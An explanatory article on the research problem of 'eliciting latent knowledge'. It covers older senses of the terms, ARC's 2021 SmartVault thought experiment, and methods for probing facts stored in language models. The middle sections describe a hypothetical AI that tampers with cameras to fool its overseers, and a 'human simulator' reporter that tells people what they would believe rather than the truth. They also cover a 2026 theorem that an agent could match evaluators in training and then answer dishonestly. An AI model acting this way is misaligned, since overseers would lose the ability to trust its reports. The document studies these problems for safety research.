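# "Eliciting latent knowledge" and the earlier uses of its words in language-model research

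## Where the words "elicit" and "latent knowledge" came from

In artificial intelligence research, eliciting knowledge from a model means extracting, in a usable form, something it learned in training. Researchers use the phrase for quite different tasks. One is asking a language model what year Einstein was born. Another is asking a model that predicts security camera footage whether the predicted footage matches what is really happening in the room.

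*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Einstein's birth year, which anyone can look up to check a model's answer. Given the words "Einstein was born in the year", a model assigns some probability to 1879, which is right, and some to 1878 and 1880, which are wrong. If the probability of 1879 is much higher than the others, the model has probably learned the fact.

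In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and might tamper with the camera watching it, so that the picture looks fine after the diamond is gone. A model that predicts this picture correctly must somehow have taken the tampering into account, but the people watching see only the picture. The report, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, to the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including where people cannot check.

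There are other uses related to these two. Factual-recall probing measures which facts a model has stored, and the Einstein question is a small example of it. Prompt optimization is an automatic search for the wording that gives a model its best score on a task. Capability elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model can reach, with whatever prompts, tools or extra training it takes. Both "elicit" and "latent knowledge" were in use before language-model research, and the older uses explain some of the confusion about the newer ones.

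### What is inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a longer answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until those probabilities are good. They stay fixed after training and contain whatever the model has retained from its training text. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change whenever the input does.

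A prompt is the text given to a model as input. Masked models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, fill a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides of it, whereas a chatbot's model continues from the end of the text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's parameters, so it can add new facts as well as bring out facts the model has already learned.

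A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to tell whether the sentence the model is processing is true. This requires access to the model's internals. Researchers also speak of "probing" a model when they only give it inputs and look at its outputs, as Wu and colleagues do.

### Getting rules out of experts

In the 1970s, AI researchers wanted to get knowledge out of people. An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying the kind of rules a specialist uses, and someone has to get those rules from the specialist. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes this process for PUFF, a Stanford program that diagnoses lung disease from breathing tests.

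PUFF's knowledge of diagnosis consisted of 55 if-then rules. One says roughly that if a patient's airway obstruction and diffusion defect are both at least mild, and two measures of lung volume are far enough above the predicted values, there is strong evidence for emphysema, with a weight of 0.9. Engineers extracted these rules, which were in no textbook, from one lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, with the help of 100 carefully chosen cases. They added rules to the program as they emerged and ran more cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated to see the wrong diagnoses that the rules so far produced. The process took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses matched the physiologist's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined.

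Feigenbaum thought experts like the physiologist couldn't simply write their rules down, because much of what they know is private. They are unable, rather than unwilling, to state it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." A second person can uncover this knowledge by patiently analyzing how the expert handles many specific problems. Feigenbaum mostly writes of "acquiring" knowledge, but he also uses "elicit" in a remark about a user who has an insight that "previously was not elicited" and so never got into the program.

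By the 1990s "knowledge elicitation" was an established term. Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995) analyzed its methods in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, and found them used in cognitive science, human factors, and research on judgment and decision making, as well as in expert systems. Elicitation had a reputation for drudgery. D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, thought this reputation too sweeping and suggested that elicitation might be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

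Researchers still use the term, but the expert can now be a language model. In *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) want to extract the stage of a breast cancer (the size of the tumor, and how far it has reached the lymph nodes) from the free text of a pathology report. Like Feigenbaum's engineers, they want explicit rules that a doctor can inspect, but they get the rules from a language model instead of interviewing a doctor. In one of their two methods, the model reads a report, reasons about it, guesses the stage and writes down some rules. It then goes through 99 more reports and may revise the rules at each. It gets no feedback on whether its guesses are right. The program accepts a revision only if the new list differs little from the old one, letter by letter, which keeps the rules stable but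 does not make them correct. The researchers check the rules against recorded stages only at the end, when they put the finished list into the prompt for 700 other reports and compare the model's answers with the stages on record.

The other method starts from the staging manual of the American Joint Committee on Cancer. A search program finds the five most relevant passages, and the language model turns them into rules, a step done only once. Lee and colleagues also call this knowledge elicitation, though the knowledge comes from the manual and the model's task is closer to summarizing. The rules from the reports do better with models that already stage cancers well by plain step-by-step reasoning, and the rules from the manual do better with models that don't. That makes sense if the report-based method draws mostly on what the model has retained from training.

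### Paying for honest forecasts

Feigenbaum's expert was willing to share their knowledge but had trouble putting it into words. Statisticians who elicit probabilities have the opposite worry. A forecaster can easily state a number for the chance of rain, but it may not be the number they believe. *The Quantification of Judgment* says this is hard to check because judgments exist solely in the assessor's mind, where nobody can compare them with the stated probability. The remedy, which goes back to the probabilist Bruno de Finetti among others, is to reward forecasters in a way that leaves them worse off if they state a number they don't believe.

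A scoring rule is a formula for that reward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write $S(P,x)$ for the reward a forecaster gets for announcing the probability distribution $P$ when the outcome is $x$, and $S(P,Q)$ for the reward the forecaster expects from announcing $P$ if they believe the distribution is $Q$. The rule is strictly proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, with equality only when $P = Q$. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects a smaller reward for announcing anything other than the distribution they believe.

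Here is a rule that does this. The forecaster announces a probability $q$ of rain and gets $1-(x-q)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If the forecaster's real belief is $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero only at $q=p$. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 70 percent, 0.75 from reporting 50 percent and 0.70 from reporting 100 percent. A scoring rule can seem fair and still reward exaggeration. For example, if a rule gives a score of $q$ when it rains and $1-q$ when it doesn't, the same forecaster expects 0.58 from reporting 70 percent and 0.70 from reporting 100 percent.

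Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to 1952, and tentatively trace the word "proper" to 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s scoring rules became a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Leonard Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

This older use of "elicit" is the closest to ELK, because its purpose is to get honest answers. It works only if the forecaster cares about the expected reward and somebody eventually finds out whether it rained, because the formula needs $x$. In the camera problem, nobody can be counted on to learn $x$.

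### Knowledge in 3.3 million abstracts

"Latent knowledge" has a separate history, and one prominent use of it comes from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and trained a small neural network to predict, from each word, the words that appear near it. Training also produces an embedding for each word, a list of 200 numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts, so "iron" should end up closer to "steel" than to "organic". The researchers programmed in no chemistry, and the network processed a compound's formula like any other string of characters.

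Formulas and ordinary words get the same kind of embedding, so one can find the compounds closest to the word "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. Some compounds close to it had never appeared in the same abstract as that word or any related keyword. Tshitoyan and colleagues treated these as predictions. For 7,663 of these candidates, physicists had already computed the power factor, which partly determines how good a thermoelectric is. The ten that the embeddings ranked highest averaged 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimeter, against 11.5 for all 7,663 candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

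They also tested the method on past research. Using only the abstracts available before a given year, they listed the top 50 predictions and checked whether those materials were later studied as thermoelectrics. On average, these compounds were eight times more likely than a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The top five from before 2009 included a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium that chemists first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and that was among the best thermoelectrics known by 2019. This test shows which materials chemists went on to study, which may not be the ones that work. The computed power factors are better evidence of that, and so is a comparison with laboratory measurements on 83 materials. In that comparison, the embeddings' ranking had a 59 percent rank correlation with the measured power factors, compared with 31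 percent for the physicists' computed values.

So the method found real knowledge that was latent in the literature, spread over more abstracts than any one chemist could read. Tshitoyan and colleagues describe it as "not directly accessible to human scientists". The paper's title uses the verb "capture" rather than "elicit", and the method doesn't question an expert who might struggle to explain what they know or a forecaster who might misreport what they believe.

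### Latent where, and to whom

"Latent" has two meanings in all this, and people slide between them without noticing.

One meaning of "latent" is "stored but not expressed". Psychologists have used the word this way since Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats learned a maze but didn't show it in their behavior until they were given a reward. Wu and colleagues mean something similar when they write that language models, after training on web text full of facts, can "latently embed the knowledge in their parameters". The birth year, for example, is stored in the parameters but not expressed until a prompt brings it out.

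The other meaning of "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is a quantity that someone cannot observe and has to infer. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to choose questions that will reduce uncertainty about a "latent entity" outside the model, such as what a student has learned or which disease a patient has.

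In this second meaning, a thing is latent relative to a particular agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the variables that an agent has immediate access to when making a decision observable, and all the others latent. Its example is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope and it stopped being latent for him. Two parties can also share the same observations but differ in what they can infer from them. For example, a drone may stream its laser distance readings to an operator who cannot interpret them, while the AI on board can use them to form a good idea of the shapes of nearby objects.

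Einstein's birth year is latent in a model in the first meaning, but it is latent for hardly anyone in the second. The camera tampering is latent in both meanings, because the model outputs only footage, which leaves its information about the tampering inside it, and the people watching cannot see the tampering. Christiano and colleagues write of a model's "latent knowledge of off-screen events", which fits either meaning, and they do not specify whose view decides what is latent. Friedl and colleagues point this out in a footnote and choose the view of whoever asks the questions, because every difficulty in the 2021 report arises where the humans cannot observe the thing in question. Christiano's abstract for a talk on the subject, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, leans toward the first meaning. It describes latent "knowledge" as what a system builds up during training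 because it helps with the task. For example, a video model might work out the positions and speeds of objects in order to predict the next frame.

If "latent" means stored, a researcher who gets "1879" out of a language model has elicited latent knowledge. The same answer doesn't count if the word means hidden from the person asking and the researcher can look it up in an encyclopedia.

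## What the 2021 report asks for

Christiano and colleagues imagine the diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecasts look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through many possible action sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good.

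This design doesn't check where the diamond is. If an action sequence swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a picture of a safe diamond, its footage looks just as good as footage from a sequence that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras would be sensible, but they don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against clever enough plans and would require the owner to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

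"Eliciting latent knowledge" favors questioning the predictor, which has to account for any tampering to forecast the footage correctly. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is easy to understand. It concerns a physical object, and nobody has to settle whether the AI is lying or what it is trying to do. If the owner could count on an honest "no", they could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works.

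### The baseline

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first infers what is going on, then turns the result into video. They attach a second output, called the reporter, to the first stage. The reporter answers questions and can draw on everything the predictor has already computed.

The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, which people can supply for easy cases but not for tampering they can't detect. For example, if a weak AI runs the SmartVault, its attempts at tampering will be crude, and people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. The obvious approach is to fine-tune the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers honestly when they can't.

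Christiano and colleagues offer fine-tuning the model on questions with known answers as a baseline, the thing "you'd try first". They find it plausible at first sight, since the predictor has to build up an understanding of the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. But they conclude that it is insufficient, and they spend most of the report looking for something better. Because this kind of fine-tuning is routine, it would be easy to mistake it for their proposal, when it is the first one they reject.

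### Two reporters with the same loss

To see what could go wrong, suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables (nodes) in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Inference means working out probabilities for the other nodes once the values of some are known. The predictor fills in the actions and the first part of the video, infers everything else, and reads off the second part. The people who label the training examples have a Bayes net too, but with different nodes. They see the actions and both parts of the video, and infer what happened in the room.

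The predictor might have a node for every point in space, giving what is at that point. People might have a single node for the location of the diamond, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An honest reporter can work out the value of the human node by searching the predictor's points for the diamond and checking which value covers its location. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator, because it answers from the predictor's own model of the world.

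The other reporter, the human simulator, ignores most of that picture. It runs the human inference on only the actions and the video, including the part the predictor has forecast, to work out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers do against the human labels. Write $h(x)$ for the label a person gives in situation $x$, $d(x)$ for the direct translator's answer and $s(x)$ for the human simulator's. The human simulator reproduces the human label everywhere, so $s(x)=h(x)$ for all $x$. The direct translator matches the label wherever both the person and the predictor have understood what happened. The training set contains only situations that are easy to understand, so

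$$d(x)=s(x)=h(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the training set.}$$

Any loss that depends only on the answers is therefore the same for both reporters. Their answers differ when the AI tampers in a way that people can't see. Then $h(x)$ is wrong, the human simulator repeats the error, and the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

More careful labeling can at best give the direct translator the same loss as the human simulator. If people make mistakes in the training set, the human simulator copies them and gets a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has an argument that training on error-free labels wouldn't produce the human simulator, not that it would.

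They expect real neural networks to be messier than Bayes nets and to use all kinds of heuristics. But a predictor could work like a Bayes net, at least in part, and it would be odd for a good training strategy to fail on such a tidy case. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of a contest held in early 2022, describes the Bayes net as just one test case, useful for making arguments precise.

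### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues reject the baseline in one round of a game that they use as their research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people reason. The builder says what reporter they hope training will produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

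All of this happens on paper. For a counterexample to count, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The breaker doesn't have to argue that the situation is likely, because one conceivable failure defeats a strategy. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean by solving ELK in the worst case.

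They give two reasons for such a harsh standard. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. And a person can test many strategies on paper against simple imaginary cases in the time it takes to program one. Under this standard, a strategy that loses the game may still work on every model anyone has built. The Alignment Research Center says its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

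After the baseline, the builder proposes getting better labels by having a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that those were exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong, so the labels now distinguish it from an honest reporter. But the breaker can respond with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all hundred. This reporter gets every training example right but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

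Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people the physics, and grant for the sake of argument that the assistants would be safe and honest. They worry that this would take too much computation, because they want a solution that needs only a little more than training the predictor alone. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. For example, training a model to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. In that case, people's understanding would lag behind the predictor's with any realistic amount of computation.

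The last attempt at better labels, called imitative generalization, is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. The breaker objects that the best picture may have no node for "diamond". People who adopted it could make excellent predictions about the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

### Penalties on the reporter

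If the two reporters give the same answers in training, the builder has to look at how they reach those answers. A regularizer is a penalty added to the loss, and it can depend on the reporter's size, speed or inner workings.

One option is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator is more like a dictionary, so the translator ought to be simpler. This holds only while the predictor's Bayes net is fairly small. Christiano and colleagues show how it fails in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. They imagine a predictor that models individual cells. The people in their example see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern for every kind of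 object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its size grows more slowly, and it is the simpler of the two when the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues are less sure of the counterexample. The direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own. If the training questions required hard enough inference, the direct translator might need less computation. They leave open whether someone could design such questions.

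Another idea is to penalize the reporter for relying on things the predictor computes late. The forecast video comes at the end, and it is suspicious if a reporter needs it to locate the diamond. The breaker answers with a careful thief, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and only then decides whether to steal it. Rigging the camera guarantees that people will believe the diamond is safe before the thief has decided whether it will be. A reporter penalized for relying on late computation can output "safe" at that point, without using anything computed afterward.

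The builder can also compare answers across situations. If two cases are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the reporter looks like a human simulator. But a bad reporter might learn to give consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could do so with little extra computation, though they call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

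The Alignment Research Center concluded that better data probably won't solve ELK, and that the loss will need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behavior. Its contest offered up to $50,000 for a strategy that survived the known counterexamples, even if the breaker could then find a new counterexample. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honorable mentions, it paid out $274,000.

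Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent. The report also advises anyone who has to deal with a powerful AI before a solution exists to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to distrust a plan if any of them reports tampering. As of 2026 there is still no general solution. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that has to express its reasoning about hidden variables as explicit statements in ordinary language, so that people can ask about those variables. This covers whatever the model can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved". Researchers still use the two reporters to explain the problem, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

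### What the model has to know

An appendix states the task more exactly. Given a model trained to get a low loss on some task, a solution to ELK supplies a modified model that does the task about as fast and about as well, takes a similar amount of computation to train, and can also answer questions in natural language. When the modified model is asked a question $Q$, it must give an answer $A$, which must not be one that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer $A'$.

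Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know", but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew better. First, the question is about something real, $Z$, that has observable effects, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Second, the model can predict how people talk about $Z$. Third, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks $Z$, which helps the model do its own task. Fourth, the model's output in this case fits a world where $A'$ is right much better than a world where $A$ is. They don't regard these signs as necessary or even quite sufficient for knowledge, and in disputed cases "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Every strategy they consider fails in cases that nobody would dispute, so the lack of a formal definition is less of a problem than it sounds.

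The report also considers only questions whose right answer would be clear to someone who understood what had happened. For example, an AI might know about viruses while the people it answers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI doesn't have to explain viruses and may say that there was miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it must not say so, because the illness then has nothing to do with whatever people have been calling miasma.

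### The related work, and what is missing from it

Christiano and colleagues end the report with a section called "Comparisons to related work", which begins with ontology identification, the problem of mapping an AI's model of the world to a human's so that goals defined in human terms still make sense to the AI. They say that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, were interested in this problem long before they were. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the 2021 report, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

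Several other problems in the section are closely related to ELK. The pointers problem is to find what in the environment, or in another model of it, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model. Christiano and colleagues consider it essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They also regard their counterexample as essentially the one Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described in "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", though he put more emphasis on errors in the labels. Truthful AI is a proposed set of norms against AI systems that misrepresent reality, and the human simulator is a simple obstacle to meeting them. ELK would also be one possible solution to sensor tampering, which has a large literature.

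The section gives the most space to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. If a single neuron stood for "the diamond is in the room", a researcher could read it and wouldn't need a reporter. But the neuron might instead stand for "a person thinks the diamond is in the room". The hard cases are familiar concepts that correspond to very complicated functions of the model's internals. A researcher searching for such a function could invent the concept instead of finding it, as a reporter can. Christiano and colleagues therefore see interpretability and fine-tuning as closely related approaches to ELK that differ mainly in method. Interpretability researchers usually study existing models, while Christiano and colleagues want something that works for any model.

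This section doesn't mention factual-recall probing or prompt optimization, and neither do the main text, the other appendices or the 114 notes. Two passages are close to these topics. In one, Christiano and colleagues say that people can certainly get predictions out of large language models, but that it will become less clear whether the models are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say. The other includes the question "What is the capital of France?", which would fit in a test of factual recall, but Alice asks it of a man named Bob. The example is about whether Bob says "Paris" because he learned it in school or because a tiny machine is controlling his neurons.

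According to a note, "narrow ontology identification" was considered as a title for the 2021 report, but a new term was chosen partly because it would be "more evocative" for readers who think mainly about machine learning. Those readers were the most likely to have met the words "eliciting" and "knowledge" in another sense.

### A formal version from 2026

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem in causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of node: chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for what an agent does, and utility nodes for what it gets rewarded for. Here the decision is an answer to a question. Variables are observable if the developers can observe them and latent if they can't, and the reward can depend only on the observable ones. A solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces a capable agent which answers questions honestly, including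 questions about latent variables.

An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\quad\text{for all }\hat y.$$

Here $\mathcal M^A$ is the agent's model of the world and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what it observes before it answers. An answer is truthful if $Y$ equals $y$. A soccer referee who trusts a linesman with a 99 percent record will occasionally make a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, which seems to suggest that we could get honest answers by rewarding true ones.

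An evaluator can only reward answers that match their own best guess about what is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An agent might acquire the goal of giving the true answer or the goal of matching the evaluator, and in training the same behavior is optimal for both. An agent with the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training, then becomes dishonest in the first situation where the evaluator is wrong. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may produce this agent. This is the same problem as with the direct translator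 and the human simulator, which also do equally well in training, but with any evaluator in place of the human.

A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents, in the sense used here, if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion is therefore close to the premise, since developers who can't tell which of two agents they will get can't be certain of getting the honest one. The proof mainly shows that the dishonest agent always exists and always does equally well. It doesn't follow that training will produce that agent, or even that it probably will. If developers knew that some penalty favored the direct translator, a strategy using that penalty would no longer be indifferent, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Friedl and colleagues limit their claim to strategies that give feedback on behavior alone, and they suggest interpretability as one way of going beyond those.

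Their other assumptions mostly make the problem easier. The agent and the developers use the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world. These assumptions remove the mismatch between human and AI concepts that the Alignment Research Center considered the core of ELK. The tie between honesty and imitation remains even without that mismatch.

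## Measuring the facts a model has stored

Scoring a model's answer about Einstein's birth year is easier than interpreting the score. A model that gets the year wrong may never have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to produce it in response to that particular question.

### The LAMA test

Most research on this problem builds on *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). A knowledge base is a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling one from ordinary text takes a series of programs, and errors in one carry over to the next. Petroni and colleagues asked whether a language model trained on such text could serve as a knowledge base instead.

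Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turns each triple into a cloze sentence, with a gap where the object should be. They define a model as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for born-in. To test the triple (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, born-in, Florence), they replaced S with the composer's name and O with a gap, which gave "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". The model then assigned a probability to each of about 21,000 words that could fill the gap. BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models in the study, gave Rome and Florence about 17 percent each, with Rome very slightly ahead, followed by Naples at 15 percent, Milan at 9 and Bologna at 8.

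The main score is precision at 1 (P@1), which is 1 for a fact if the model ranks the right object first and 0 otherwise. BERT therefore gets 0 for Conti's birthplace, the same as if it had ranked Florence last. Precision at 10 is 1 if the right object is anywhere in the top ten. The score for a whole collection is the average score within each relation, averaged across relations.

BERT-large has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by later standards, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. On the largest collection, T-REx, with 34,039 facts in 41 relations, it scored 32.3 percent. It scored 10.5 percent on facts about people's births and deaths, 19.2 percent on common-sense facts such as "ravens can fly", and 17.4 percent on 305 questions from a reading comprehension test. For comparison, Petroni and colleagues tested a program designed to extract facts from text. Given sentences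 that contained the answers and generous help in matching names, it scored 33.8 percent on T-REx and 7.6 percent on births and deaths. BERT-large, which was not trained to store facts, did about as well as this program. But its scores were very uneven, with 74.5 percent on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, and 1.4 percent on dates of birth.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

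Some of BERT's answers scored zero only because their spelling or form differed from the answer key. Its top prediction for the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes was "Labour", but the key has "Labor". It also completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" instead of "dog".

The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the example of DirectX, which Microsoft developed. When BERT completes "DirectX is developed by ___", it ranks Intel first, with a probability of about 35 percent, and Microsoft second, with 11 percent. When it completes "___ released the DirectX", it ranks Microsoft first. The parameters are the same both times, so whatever links DirectX to Microsoft was already in the model when it answered Intel. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a prompt may fail to retrieve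 a fact because the model learned it from sentences quite unlike the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the score from any one prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows, and Petroni and colleagues say the same of their templates. Because a better prompt can raise the bound, Jiang and colleagues searched for better prompts automatically.

The argument needs one more assumption, which is that the model doesn't get answers right by luck. Suppose a model has stored a share $s$ of the facts in a test, produces a stored fact with probability $r$, and guesses a fact it hasn't stored with probability $g$. Its expected score is

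$$A = s\,r + (1-s)\,g.$$

If $g$ is zero, $A$ cannot exceed $s$, so the score is a lower bound on the share of facts the model has stored. But if the model has stored 10 percent of the facts, produces 80 percent of those, and correctly guesses 20 percent of the rest, it scores 26 percent, more than twice the share it has stored.

On the T-REx part of LAMA, always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0 percent, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. This strategy works because some answers are much more common than others. For example, more than half of the right answers for native languages are French. When Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct answer equal weight, the same strategy scored only 2.2 percent.

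A model can also guess some answers from a name alone. *E-BERT* (2019) describes a harder version of LAMA that leaves out facts a model could guess this way. To check the question about the actor Jean Marais's language, the researchers asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, then asked the same about "Marais". If BERT answered French for either name, they dropped the question, because a right answer would be poor evidence that BERT knew anything about the man himself. The same doubt applies to Conti, because BERT's top five guesses are all Italian cities and the name alone could have suggested Italy.

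*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that newer models fail to produce facts they have stored. It used models that can either answer at once or write out reasoning first. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the repeated sentence "Let me think." On 1,000 hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with this filler. The filler contains no facts, so it can't have supplied the extra answers. Part of the gain could come from switching the model into its reasoning mode, but a single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the additional computation seems to matter as well.

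### Asking without a question

Wu and colleagues call the task "latent knowledge estimation" and would rather avoid prompts. They object that prompts can contain hints. In earlier work, "x is elected y" got better results than "x has the position of y", but the word "elected" rules out answers like "professor" and favors ones like "president". The word "released" may have given BERT a similar hint about DirectX. A researcher who picks the best of an unlimited number of prompts also risks fitting the prompt to the test. Wu and colleagues argue that a model may have stored a fact but misinterpret the prompt, and that a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, which makes models hard to compare.

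Their input is a list of examples with no question. To test Einstein's birth year, they might give the model "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and see whether it continues with 1879. For a subject $x$ and a relation $r$, the input is

$$\sigma(x,r) = x_1\,y_1\;x_2\,y_2\;\dots\;x_n\,y_n\;x,$$

where each pair $x_i, y_i$ is a true example of the relation. The model has to work out from the pairs what it is supposed to supply. One pair may not be enough. After "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", the model Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. With four pairs it gave 1939, the right year of birth.

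Wu and colleagues settled on 50 pairs. They also altered 40 pairs in a list of 200. Replacing the laureates in those pairs with invented people had little effect on the other answers, but giving real laureates the wrong birth years made the model much less confident about the people listed near them.

LAMA accepts only answers that are a single token. To allow longer ones, Wu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it:

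$$P(y\mid\sigma)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}P\big(y^{(i)}\mid \sigma,\,y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(i-1)}\big).$$

For example, if a model splits 1879 into "18" and "79", and gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and "79" a probability of 0.8 after "18", the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. The test compares this with the probabilities of 99 wrong answers taken from other facts with the same relation. The fact counts as known if the right answer is the most probable of the hundred, so random guessing scores 1 percent.

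Wu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary prompts on four models and 12 relations. When the models could generate any text, the example pairs gave an average accuracy of 0.61, against 0.45 for prompts written by people and 0.32 for prompts mined from text by a program. On the multiple-choice test, which removes problems with the format of the answer, the figures were 0.78, 0.71 and 0.50. The advantage over human-written prompts was therefore more than half gone on this test, falling from 0.16 to 0.07.

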